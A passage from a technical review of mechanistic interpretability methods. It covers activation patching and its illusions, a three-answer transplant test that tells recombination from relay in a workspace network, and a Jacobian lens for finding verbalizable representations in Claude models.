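Patching the whole state at some point transfers everything the network computed there, but patching a learned direction within that state can have a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS on 90 tasks in fourteen models, patching the last state before the final readout, where patching the whole state has a normalised effect of exactly 1. With the usual penalty, the median effect of the learned directions was between 1.64 and 3.00, depending on the model.

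Patching a state along one direction can change the output more than patching the whole state, because the rest of the state can change the output the opposite way. Let Δ be the donor state minus the recipient state, and let w be the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the state. To a first approximation, patching the whole state changes the logit difference by w · Δ, while patching along a unit vector v changes it by (w · v)(v · Δ). Tanyel and Ayvaz give the example Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), where patching the whole state has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w, about (0.92, 0.38), has an effect of 1.307 · 0.924 = 1.207. Patching along the direction at right angles to it has an effect of −0.207, and the two effects add up to 1. The larger effect is therefore not evidence of how cleanly a direction isolates the content.

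The usual DAS loss keeps rewarding larger effects even past the effect of swapping the whole input, so it tends to find directions that exceed it. When Tanyel and Ayvaz started from the same directions but trained them to match the whole-input effect, the median effect was within 3% of that target. Most of the excess therefore came from the training objective.

The problem also arises in the middle of the network. In six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 places that the change of input could reach. At one word of a film review, patching the whole state had an effect of 0.09, while patching the DAS direction had an effect of 0.86. Much of the total excess came from attention, since 58% of it disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz kept the later attention weights fixed. Patching a learned direction can make later heads attend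 to a word that they mostly ignore even when the donor's full state is patched in. An experimenter looking for consumers could therefore count heads that attend to the word because of the patch.

Benchmarks that rank methods by how strongly or how often a patch produces the expected answer, such as CausalGym and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB, 2025), can reward excess effect, meaning an effect larger than that of patching the whole state. On CausalGym, the median DAS score is two to three times the score for patching the whole state, and Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute this lead to excess effect rather than a better choice of where to patch. MIB also reports a whole-state baseline, so the same comparison is possible there. A score based on switched answers can hide the excess, because an overshoot counts the same as an exact match wherever patching the whole state already switches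 the answer.

### Waking a dormant pathway

In the most extreme case, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching one of its directions does. Makelov and colleagues use a tiny network to show how this can happen. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2 · h2 + h3, which equals x. Like s3 in the four-component example, h1 varies with the input but does not affect the output. h2 would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so it is dormant. Only h3 carries x to the output.

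Suppose the recipient has x = 1, the donor has x = 5, and the experimenter patches along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines h1 and h2. The amount along this direction is 1/√2 in the recipient and 5/√2 in the donor, so the patch adds 2 to both h1 and h2. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the donor's. The patch produced this output without changing h3, the only value that the network uses. The difference in h1 has no effect on the output by itself, but the patch carried it into h2, where it did.

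Makelov and colleagues argue that this can happen in real MLP layers. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden values and multiplies them by a matrix that produces only 768 numbers for the shared state, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden values have no effect on the layer's output. They used DAS to find a direction in layer 8's MLP that seemed to hold the position of the repeated name. Both prompts have the same right answer, so calculating the normalised effect would mean dividing by a number close to zero. They instead measured how far the score margin of "Mary" over "John" fell, where 100% means that the average margin falls to zero.

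| What they patched | Drop in margin | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's hidden values | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole shared state after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The DAS direction in the shared state | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching all of the MLP's hidden values slightly strengthened the right answer, while patching one direction among them cut its margin almost in half. Most of this effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output. They consider patches to the shared state less prone to the illusion and present the direction they found there as a success.

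Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that a faithful direction can also lie partly in dimensions that don't affect the next step, because nothing forces a network to keep those dimensions constant. Their example is h3 in the tiny network. After they removed the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output, patching gave 1.8 instead of 5, so h3 would fail the test even though it is the only value that carries the signal.

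The calculation depends, however, on whether the remaining part is rescaled to length 1. Wu and colleagues used it without rescaling, as (0, 0.4, 0.2), which has a length of about 0.45. They state that rescaling would make the gap larger. But with the unit vector (0, 2, 1)/√5, the patching formula adds 1.6 to h2 and 0.8 to h3, and the output is 2 · 1.6 + 1.8 = 5.

The direction h3 therefore passes the test. The direction that Makelov and colleagues built to be misleading also passes, because the network has a single output and only one direction can affect it. The tiny network shows how a dormant pathway can arise, but not whether the test detects one.

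Wu and colleagues' other objections concern the evidence from GPT-2. The model gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so they read a switch rate of 4.2% as a failure to find any structure. They add that a drop in margin can look large when little has changed. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the margin halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so three components that each removed half of the margin would together switch the answer.

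The dispute matters for global availability even if "illusion" is the wrong word. A component that would respond to h2 cannot use the content in any ordinary run, because the content never reaches h2. The patch supplies the missing connection, so its success does not show that the content was available.

### States the network never produces

Replacing s1 by −x gives the state (−x, x, x, y), which no story produces, because the first three entries are always equal. This caused no problem in the example, but if C responded only to a sum with absolute value of at least 2, the patch would have stopped it from responding. Replacing all three entries gives a natural state but no longer shows which entry C reads. Finer patches locate a content more precisely but take the state further from normal.

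Grant and colleagues give a general proof that patching can produce states outside the set of natural ones. For example, if natural states fill a circle of radius r, combining the first coordinate of one state with the second coordinate of another can give a point r√2 from the centre. They also found that three common methods, including a version of DAS, produced patched states that differed measurably from natural ones.

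They call such a difference harmless if later computation ignores it, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that is inactive in natural states. In one example, a unit computes max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), which is 0 for every natural state of two classes. Adding the difference between the class averages to the state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit then outputs 0.5, which alone flips the classification. This may not matter to an experimenter who only wants to control the output, but it reveals little about how the network normally classifies.

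Grant and colleagues propose a penalty that keeps patched states close to the average natural state with the intended contents. At small strengths, it reduced the difference between patched and natural states in a 7-billion-parameter model without lowering accuracy. They caution that it does not rule out hidden pathways.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested how often DAS exploits such pathways by planting them in four language models. The planted pathways were inactive on every test prompt and responded only when a patch pushed later activity out of its normal range. When the task was choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of DAS's successes got most of their margin from the three more visible kinds of planted pathway. On subject–verb agreement, the share ranged from 0.2% to 76%. On the pronoun task, successes that depended on a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural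 states than genuine ones did, so distance from natural states was a poor warning sign.

Liu and Chen's test holds later neurons within their normal range and measures how much of the answer's margin disappears. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches depended heavily on unusual activity. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on agreement looked suspicious when they barred DAS from the most important directions. The test caught 80–94% of successes through the visible planted pathways, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. DAS will therefore often use a dormant pathway when one is available, but there is little evidence so far that standard patches in ordinary models do so.

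### Alignments that fit any algorithm

The map A in the general formula can be nonlinear. According to Liu and Chen's summary, Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that a sufficiently flexible map can align any network with any algorithm. Grant and colleagues note that this holds under certain assumptions.

The four-component example shows how a false algorithm can pass. Component A reads s1 and outputs the country. Suppose someone claims that the network first computes whether the country and the period match (x · y), then recovers the country from that, since (x · y) · y = x. A nonlinear map can multiply s1, s2 and s3 by s4, which gives (x · y, x · y, x · y, y). Multiplying those three by s4 again restores the original state.

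Suppose the recipient story is set in present-day France, (1, 1, 1, 1), and the donor story in France in the past, (1, 1, 1, −1). The map turns the donor's state into (−1, −1, −1, −1). Swapping in its first three entries and undoing the map gives (−1, −1, −1, 1), so A outputs Japan, although both stories take place in France. The false algorithm predicts this output, as it does for every pair of stories, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100% even though A never uses x · y. Testing on new pairs would not help, and neither would checking for unnatural states, because the patched state is that of an ordinary story set in present-day Japan.

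The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which also resemble the way a transformer's components read the shared state. Linear maps are not a complete safeguard, however. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that Sutter and colleagues found some that scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, and suggested that such a map may learn the task itself.

### Which components took the content up

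A successful patch, like a damaging ablation, does not show how many components use the content. If patching the country at "Marseille" changes the model's answers about the currency, the capital and the language, three components may each have read the country, or a single component may have looked up all three answers.

To distinguish these cases, the experimenter must record the outputs of the later components as well as the final answer. Path patching can then separate components that read the country directly from those that react to another component's output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) points out that patching claims usually assume the components under study account for every causal route, and redundancy makes this assumption hard to check. Even a component that reads the country directly may only pass it along without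 combining it with anything else.

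## Telling use from forwarding: the three-answer transplant test

A component that receives a content may combine it with its own information, or it may pass on an answer another component has already worked out. In their 2026 preprint *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, Diaoxuan He and Linqian Wu call the first recombination and the second relay, and they design a form of activation patching in which the two lead to different outputs.

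Suppose a network has two modules that exchange messages. The holder module has records of who has each object, and the location module has records of where each person is. The location module answers the question "Where is the football?" The network answers correctly, but it fails when the experimenter cuts the channel between the modules. Both results fit recombination, in which the holder module sends the name "Jeff" and the location module looks up where Jeff is. They also fit relay if the holder module can read the location records too. In relay, the holder module computes that the football is in the room and sends "room", which the location module repeats.

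An ordinary patch often cannot distinguish use from forwarding either. Suppose Jeff is in the room and Bill is in the hospital, and the donor input differs only in that Bill has the football. The output is "hospital" whether the patched message carries "Bill" and the location module looks up his location, or the message carries "hospital" and the module repeats it.

### Three answers from one patch

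He and Wu choose a donor in which the locations differ as well. In the recipient, as before, Jeff is in the room with the football and Bill is in the hospital. In the donor, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The experimenter transplants the holder module's message from the donor run into the recipient run.

| What the location module does with the message | Answer | Whose facts the answer reflects |
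|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | room | holder and location from the recipient |
| Relays the donor's answer | kitchen | holder and location from the donor |
| Recombines it with its own records | hospital | holder from the donor, location from the recipient |

He and Wu call "hospital" the hybrid answer. Neither run outputs it without the transplant, so the location module cannot produce it by copying the donor's answer. They tested only cases in which all three answers differ, and selected these cases using the facts, not any model's output.

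The test needs at least three possible answers. In the four-component example, component B outputs x · y, which is either +1 or −1. The hybrid answer differs from both the recipient's and the donor's only if the donor has the opposite x and the opposite y, but then the recipient's and donor's answers are equal. An unchanged output could then mean either that B ignored the transplant or that it repeated the donor's answer.

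Earlier experiments on how language models retrieve information used similar donors. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) took the middle-layer state at the last position of a run that asked for the city of a story and copied it into a run on a different story, about Bob in Paris. The model then answered the donor's question from the recipient's story. They also forced the middle layers to handle only the question and the late layers only the story, in 106 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. In 98 of these combinations, the right answer kept at least 70% of its original probability.

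In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) designed a transplant test in which each of three hypotheses predicts a different answer. The recipient text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks about Tim. The donor text lists Ann second, pairs her with pie, and asks about her. A transplanted state that carries the position in the list should produce "jam", one that carries the name "Ann" should produce "ale", and one that points directly at the answer should produce "pie". They also counted outputs that fitted none of the three, since the test could otherwise attribute an output to one of the hypotheses when all three were wrong. In lists of 20 groups, position alone explained only about 20% of the answers about the middle of the list.

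In this design, "pie" is also the donor's own answer, so it could result from transplanting either a finished answer or a pointer that the recipient still has to follow. Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed a further experiment to distinguish the two. The answer "kitchen" is ambiguous in the same way, and to resolve this an experimenter has to examine what the location module looks up as well as what it outputs.

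### A network with one known channel

Several groups have designed networks with a built-in workspace. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) describes specialist modules that compete to write to a small shared memory, which all of them then read. In *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025) trained a network to add by sending a digit repeatedly through a module that increases it by one. On sums left out of training, it did better than two standard kinds of network in all but one comparison.

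He and Wu object that researchers judge workspace networks by performance and ablation, which show that the workspace helps but not what the modules compute with it. This is a little unfair to Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen, who also inspected the workspace and saw the digit count up step by step. But they had built the adding module by hand in the version they examined most closely, so they already knew which module did the adding.

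He and Wu trained AFGW (Access-First Global Workspace), a small language model with 6.9 million parameters, in which they could list every route between modules. Each input gives facts about four objects, four people and four places, in sentences such as "The holder of football is Jeff." and "Jeff is in the room." Of the four modules, the holder module reads only sentences about who has what, and the location module reads only sentences about where people are. The other two read no facts and only compete for the workspace.

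The modules go through four rounds to produce each token of the answer. In each round, a module that has facts forms queries, which are vectors that it compares with its records to select what to read. It then updates its own state and writes a message. Every module receives the same mixture of the messages,

b_next = π₀p₀ + π₁p₁ + π₂p₂ + π₃p₃

where p₀ to p₃ are the four messages and π₀ to π₃ are weights that the network computes. An empty message takes up the remaining weight, so that all five weights add up to 1. The broadcast b enters each module's queries in the next round, so one module's message can change what another looks up. No module reads the messages from the last round.

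The component that produces the words cannot access the workspace. For a question about where an object is, this component receives the question, the answer so far, and the location module's state and lookups. He and Wu decided which module reads which facts and which one answers each type of question. They trained everything else only on final answers, so no training signal specified what the holder module should send.

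### Does the model depend on the broadcast, and for what?

Four AFGW models, trained on two sets of data, correctly answered 2,006 of 2,048 (98%) questions that needed both kinds of fact. When He and Wu set every broadcast to zero, accuracy fell by 69 to 78 percentage points on these questions, but by at most 2.3 on questions that needed only one kind of fact.

They also calculated how much of this loss the design makes unavoidable. With the broadcast off, the answer can depend only on the question and the answering module's own records, so inputs that share both must get the same answer. If "room" is right for six of ten such inputs and "kitchen" for four, the model can get at most six right. The best possible guesses from this information would average 46–53% on the test questions, but the models scored only 21–27%. Training had made the models depend on the broadcast more than the design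 required.

To test what the broadcast carries, He and Wu transplanted the holder module's third-round message, the last one that can affect the location module's lookup. For questions that go from a place to an object, the two modules swap roles. The models gave the hybrid answer in 1,990 of 2,048 cases (97.2%), compared with 9 (0.4%) without the transplant. They gave the donor's answer in 20 cases and the original answer in 15. Replacing a message with itself, or transplanting a message from the last round, changed nothing.

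These cases are not all independent, because two models shared each set of 512 test cases. Four earlier models with less training gave the hybrid answer in only 61–73% of cases, but they were also worse at the task, with 64–75% accuracy. He and Wu compared each model's output after the transplant with its answer when the input really contained the donor's holders and the recipient's locations. The two matched in 90–96% of cases, including cases where both were wrong. So the shortfall came mostly from errors that the models also made without a transplant.

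### How the message acts

The broadcast can affect the answer in two ways. It can change the answering module's queries, and so what the module looks up, or it can change the module's state directly. He and Wu separated these effects with two further interventions in the last round. Restoration keeps the transplanted broadcast but gives the module back its original queries. Installation keeps the original broadcast but gives the module the queries that the transplant caused. The table shows how often the models then gave the hybrid answer.

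| | Original queries | Queries caused by the transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Original broadcast | 0.4% | 97.2% |
| Transplanted broadcast | 0.4% | 97.2% |

Restoring the original queries brought back the original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, and installing the changed queries alone reproduced the transplant's output in 2,047 of 2,048. Both tests are necessary because an effect can pass one and fail the other. If an effect were the product of the broadcast and the queries, each 0 originally and 1 after the transplant, restoring the queries would remove it (1 · 0 = 0), but installing them alone would not produce it (0 · 1 = 0). In these results, the changed queries account for nearly the whole effect.

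The lookups changed as recombination predicts. The weight on the record needed for the hybrid answer (Bill's, in the example) rose from about 0.01 to between 0.52 and 0.63. When He and Wu took the queries from a donor in which a third person, Cara, had the football, the models gave Cara's location in 572 of 586 cases, compared with 2 without the intervention, so the queries pick out a particular person. With the transplant in place, shifting the queries by the same distance in a random direction left 93–97% of the transplant's effect intact.

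### Relay, recombination and an unused broadcast

To check that the test doesn't always report recombination, He and Wu ran it on small networks whose design fixes the answer. In the relay networks, the part that produces the output receives only the sender's message, so the sender must compute the answer. In the recombination networks, the sender passes on information about the person, and the receiving module looks up the rest. The test classified all 4,096 cases correctly.

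They then trained two models of the same design in which the sender could read both kinds of fact. For one model, in every training example that needed both kinds of fact, they replaced the receiving module's relevant records with random ones, so only the sender could work out the answer. They kept the right answer unchanged. The control model trained on intact records. They tested both models with intact records on the same 512 questions.

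| Result out of 512 | Trained with random records | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 512 | 510 |
| Right answers with the broadcast off | 90 | 119 |
| Donor's answer after an ordinary patch | 512 | 512 |
| Donor's answer after a three-answer transplant | 512 | 0 |
| Hybrid answer after a three-answer transplant | 0 | 512 |

Accuracy, ablation and the ordinary patch give almost the same results for the two models, but the three-answer transplant separates them completely. The read tests show that the relay model's broadcast was not acting as a pointer for a lookup. On another set of questions, restoring the original queries did not return any of the relay model's changed outputs to the original answer.

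Four further models learned to relay even though He and Wu randomised the records in only a quarter of these training examples. These models gave the donor's answer in 428 to 512 of 512 cases. With intact records, however, models recombined even when the sender could have computed the whole answer. In four such models, the output followed a change to the receiving module's records in 4,578 of 4,650 trials, and a change to the sender's copy in only 33.

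A network can also have a broadcast and barely use it. In the network that kept nearly all its right answers when He and Wu zeroed what its modules received, a single module reads all the facts, and the output component can read the workspace directly. Transplanting a donor's broadcast into all four rounds changed none of the 2,048 outputs, but the network lost 405 right answers when the workspace was zeroed where the output component reads it. The workspace stored output, while the module that read the facts chained the lookups itself. Checking only for specialised modules, competition and a shared broadcast would not have revealed this, because the network has all three.

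### One message, three consumers

To test breadth, He and Wu trained two models with one sender and three consumers, which hold records of people's locations, colours and access rights. A single message about who has an object implies a different hybrid answer for each consumer. After a transplant, all three consumers gave their own hybrid answers in 84% of 1,024 trials, compared with 3% without it. This was almost as high as the models' ability allowed, since they got all three answers right in 85% of trials before any transplant. The three consumers never all copied the donor's answers in the same trial. Intervening on one consumer's queries left the other two unchanged.

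This is direct evidence that several consumers use one content, but the consumers are more alike than the definition of global availability suggests. All three take a person's name and look up a different kind of record about that person. *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (2020) lists as an open question how many modules a workspace must connect before it counts as global. This experiment does not answer that question, and adding more lookups of the same kind would not answer it either.

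### When the broadcast is not the only route

Real networks usually have more than one route between components, so He and Wu added a second connection between the two fact-reading modules. They trained two models with the workspace zeroed in half of the examples, so that either route could support the answer. Zeroing the workspace then made only 22 of 512 answers wrong in one model and 6 in the other. A transplant still moved 76 and 134 outputs, respectively, to the hybrid answer, while random changes of the same size moved 3 and 2.

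Zeroing the broadcast caused only a small loss, partly because training had prepared the models for exactly that change. When the broadcast was replaced with one from another input, the models lost 96 and 84 answers. As with the backup heads in GPT-2 small, a small loss after ablation does not show that a content is unused.

He and Wu also tried the test on a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model first answers a question about ownership with a name. The user then supplies a list of names and locker codes and asks for the code of the person just named. He and Wu replaced the state at the name, after an early layer, with the state from a donor run. Hybrid answers rose from 12 to 71 of 128. In 70 of the 72 cases where the output changed, both read tests succeeded on the attention weights the model used to consult the list, compared with 2 of 72 for random changes of the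 same size.

The transplant did not change the other 56 outputs. When He and Wu blanked out the name for later attention, the model still got 69 of 128 questions right, compared with 100 normally, so it had another way to find the owner. The result shows that a pretrained transformer can combine a transplanted name with a list in its prompt, but not how widely the name was available, because He and Wu examined only one place where the model had to use it.

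### What the test needs

The evidence for the method comes mainly from one recent preprint and the small models built for it. The questions put to these models use fixed templates, and every input has an exact table of facts that a program can use to calculate the three answers. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, defends such simplified systems as a way to make a theory's claims concrete enough to check. She also notes that a few interacting units can often implement the mechanisms that theories propose, and that we cannot check whether the result is conscious. AFGW can therefore clarify what "use of a broadcast" means, but it is not evidence that large models work this way.

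In a large model, the experimenter first has to find a state that carries the content and a consumer that reads it. He and Wu suggest workspace-like representations, such as the J-space that Anthropic describes, as the next target, but researchers would have to identify the consumers of those representations before they could apply the tests.

The test also cannot tell use from forwarding when the answer depends on a fact stored in the weights. Suppose the recipient story is set in France, the donor story in Japan, and both ask for the currency. A component that receives "Japan" and looks up the currency gives "yen", and so does one that receives "yen" and repeats it. The hybrid answer always matches the donor's because the weights are the same in both runs. In AFGW the locations come from the input, so they can differ between runs.

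An experimenter could work around this by putting a new fact in the recipient's prompt, for example that traders in this story pay with shells in Japan and with salt in France. The recipient's answer is then "salt", the donor's is "yen" and the hybrid answer is "shells". This would test whether the component can combine the country with a new rule, but it would not show how the component normally finds the yen.

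### Whether forwarding counts as use

On the broad definition from Baker and colleagues, a system actually uses a state if the state has a causal effect on later processing, including a delayed effect through memory. Relay meets this condition, since the answer fails without the message. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) also requires operations that are sensitive to what the state is about. A module that would repeat any word it received seems to fail this condition, but a sceptic could say that a lookup matching "Bill" in a message to "Bill" in a record fails it too. Recombination is better evidence of use than relay, but it does not by itself show that the system handles the name as a name of someone.

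Consumer-based accounts handle this more neatly, because they define a message's content as the condition under which its consumer's response succeeds. The response of a location module that looks up Bill succeeds if Bill has the football, while the response of one that repeats "kitchen" succeeds if the football is in the kitchen, so the two modules consume different contents. The transplant test therefore helps determine what the message means to its consumer, which neither a probe nor an ablation could do.

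The pair of models with different training data provides the kind of historical evidence that Millikan's account requires. Looking up the person reduced the error during training when the records were intact. It would not have done so with random records, where repeating the sender's answer reduced the error instead. The transplant also produces a clear case of misrepresentation. The message makes the location module treat Bill as the holder although Jeff has the football, and the resulting error is the one we would expect from this false content. The transplant doesn't show whether the message is a statement ("Bill has the football") or an instruction ("look up Bill"), since either would produce "hospital".

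Each of these verdicts holds for a particular task and place in the network. *Representation in large language models* (2025) criticises Harding's criteria for tying representation to a task, which it argues makes the resulting claims less general. This is less of a drawback for claims of global availability, which concern many tasks and so require an experimenter to test many of them anyway.

Forwarding a content should count as using it when delivering that content is itself the task. A module that reports where the football is uses "the football is in the kitchen" for one purpose, reporting it. It does not use "Bill has the football", even if the sender computed the location from that. A head that copies "France" from one position to another only passes the content along, so it should not count as a consumer, although a component that reads the copy may.

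Counting only recombination as use would be too strict, because a component can also use content without adding any fact from the current input. For example, it might turn "France" into "euro", or a digit into the next digit. The transplant test can confirm one important kind of use, but a component that gives no hybrid answer may still use the content in another way.

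## The Jacobian lens: finding contents that are ready for report and reasoning

To apply the three-answer test to a large language model, an experimenter first has to find a state that carries a content other components might read. The Jacobian lens is one way to do this. For every token in the model's vocabulary, it gives a direction in the shared state. A small push in that direction makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They tested it mainly on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key tests on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

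### From derivatives to a list of words

A slight change to one number in the shared state h at layer ℓ and position t travels through the remaining layers and shifts the final state at position t and, through attention, at later positions. If the change is very small, each number in the final state shifts in proportion to it. The Jacobian is the matrix of these proportions. Its entry in row i and column j is the derivative of the final state's i-th number with respect to the j-th number of h.

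One Jacobian describes one text and one pair of positions. Gurnee and colleagues took 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, similar to the text that models learn from in pretraining. They averaged the Jacobians over all sequences, all positions t and all positions t′ from t onward, which gives one matrix per layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

To read a state h at that layer, they compute

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

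Here J_ℓ stands in for all the layers after ℓ. The rest is the model's usual final readout, where norm is the normalisation and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities are the words that the state, on average, disposes the model to say. Apart from the normalisation, a token's score is the dot product v · h, where v is the token's row in the matrix W_U J_ℓ, called its J-lens vector.

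For example, Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the lens lists "spider", a word that occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer.

### Why the average matters

A Jacobian from a single text mixes the model's general tendency to talk about a content with how it uses that content in that text. Suppose a push along direction a raises the score of "France" by 0.5 in each of three texts, while a push along direction b raises it by 2 in the first text and lowers it by 1 in the other two. In the first text, b looks like the better direction for "France", but the average effect over all three texts is 0.5 for a and 0 for b.

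A direction with a high average makes the model more likely to produce the word in many situations, including some where the word is not about to come up. Gurnee and colleagues call such states "poised" for speech, using the same word Block uses for access. The lens therefore measures a disposition, as the definition of global availability requires, but specifically a disposition to produce words.

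Averaging over ten sequences was enough for the lens to do better than the two other lenses described below, and more data brought modest gains.

### Probes, the logit lens and the tuned lens

A linear probe uses labelled examples to find a direction along which the state varies with the label. The Jacobian lens is instead computed from how the later layers use the state, so it needs no labels. In the four-component example, a probe reads the country from s3 with 100% accuracy, although no component reads that entry. If we treat the outputs of A to D as the final state, every derivative with respect to s3 is zero, so the lens gives s3 no weight.

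The same example shows two ways the lens can miss a content. The sign function is flat on both sides of zero, so a small change to s1 changes none of the outputs, and the lens misses the country even though three components read it. B outputs sign(s1) · s4, so its derivative with respect to s4 is +1 in French stories and −1 in Japanese ones, which averages to zero. Only D's response to s4 remains nonzero after averaging. The example is extreme because transformers respond more smoothly, but an average first-order effect can miss any component that responds only past a threshold or whose response reverses with the context.

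The logit lens, an older method, multiplies a middle layer's state directly by W_U, as if J_ℓ were the identity matrix. This works in late layers, where directions already have their final-layer meaning, but less well in earlier ones. The tuned lens fits a linear map and a constant for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction.

The three lenses differ on a question that requires identifying Mars before giving the answer "red". Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 by depth in the network. As the layers progressed, the Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments of words below layer 58. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward, without showing the intermediate step.

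The lenses were tested on six sets of prompts, each requiring a known intermediate word that was in neither the prompt nor the output. The Jacobian lens recovered these words best on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. On multi-step questions, removing its direction for the intermediate word disturbed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's direction. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word. The tuned lens was the best at this but recovered the fewest intermediate words, so a lens that predicts the answer well may be poor at identifying the contents that produce it.

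### The J-space and the coordinate swap

A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in its shared state, so weighted sums of the J-lens vectors can in principle produce any state. To separate the states that the lens describes well from those it does not, Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of states that are weighted sums of k J-lens vectors, with no negative weights. They usually set k to 25 or less. The J-space component of a state is the nearest point in the J-space, and the remainder is the rest of the state.

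Suppose a state has two entries and the vocabulary has three words, with J-lens vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). If k = 1, the point in the J-space nearest to the state (3, 1) is (3, 0), and the remainder is (0, 1). If k = 2, the J-space contains the whole state. So the part of a representation that lies inside the J-space depends partly on the researcher's choice of k. In Claude's middle layers, the J-space component accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the state, beyond what equally many random directions would explain.

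To exchange one word for another, they express the state in terms of the two words' vectors and swap the coefficients. If V is the matrix whose columns are the two vectors and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, then

c = V⁺h and h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ swaps the two entries of c. Suppose v_France = (1, 0, 0), v_China = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2.6, 0.8, 5). The part of h that the two vectors can express is 2 · v_France + 1 · v_China, so c = (2, 1). After the swap, the coefficients are (1, 2) and the state is (2.2, 1.6, 5). The third entry does not change. The pseudoinverse is necessary because the vectors overlap, and plain dot products would give 2.6 and 2.2 instead of 2 and 1.

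Unlike activation patching, the swap uses no donor run, so it cannot carry over an answer that a donor run already computed. It could still introduce part of an answer if, for example, the J-lens vector for "ant" overlapped with the one for "6".

### Report: inside and outside the J-space

In the first test, the model had to think of an item from one of fourteen categories, such as sports, and then name it. Just before Sonnet 4.5 said "Soccer", the lens listed "Soccer". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" at every position, the model said it had been thinking of rugby. The content the lens found therefore affected the answer. Anthropic's accompanying summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), contrasts this with a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

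The researchers also told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to the model's internal states over the user's message. The model reported detecting lightning, but did not say the word earlier in its reply. Adding the vector thus made the content available for report without forcing the model to say it immediately.

The method nearly guarantees these results, because a J-lens vector is by definition a direction that raises a word's score. A harder test starts from a representation chosen without the lens. For each concept, the researchers recorded the model's state just before it answered a "Tell me about" prompt for that concept, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a J-space component, made from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for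 a median of only 6–7% of the variance. They then repeated the naming test with each part, rescaled to the same size.

The J-space component put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Clamping the relevant J-lens coordinates, which means holding them at their original values at every position and layer, eliminated the remainder's effect. That small effect had therefore depended on later layers writing the concept into the J-space.

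The comparison still favours the J-space, because the decomposition assigns to it the directions that most resemble those that make the model produce words, and reporting a concept means producing words. But the comparison does show that the larger part of a concept's representation is nearly useless for reporting it.

### Two-step reasoning

Reasoning is a more independent test because the changed content is not the word the model will say. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", Sonnet 4.5 answered "6" instead of "8". On 50 such questions, with a randomly chosen replacement from the same category, the answer fit the replacement in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and in 54% for Haiku 4.5.

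If the vector for "ant" worked only because it contained some "6", swapping the intermediate word and swapping the answer should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%. A hidden "6" therefore probably doesn't explain most of the effect, though it could still contribute a little.

They then ran the inside–outside comparison on 90 questions. To represent an intermediate such as China, they averaged the states from prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. The J-space component, now made from 25 vectors, accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance. The table gives the success rates for both tests. The report test counts a trial as a success if the new item is among the top five answers, while the reasoning test requires the new answer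 to come first, so success rates can be compared within a column but not between columns.

| What they swapped | Report | Two-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space component of the concept's representation | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space clamped | 0% | 6% |

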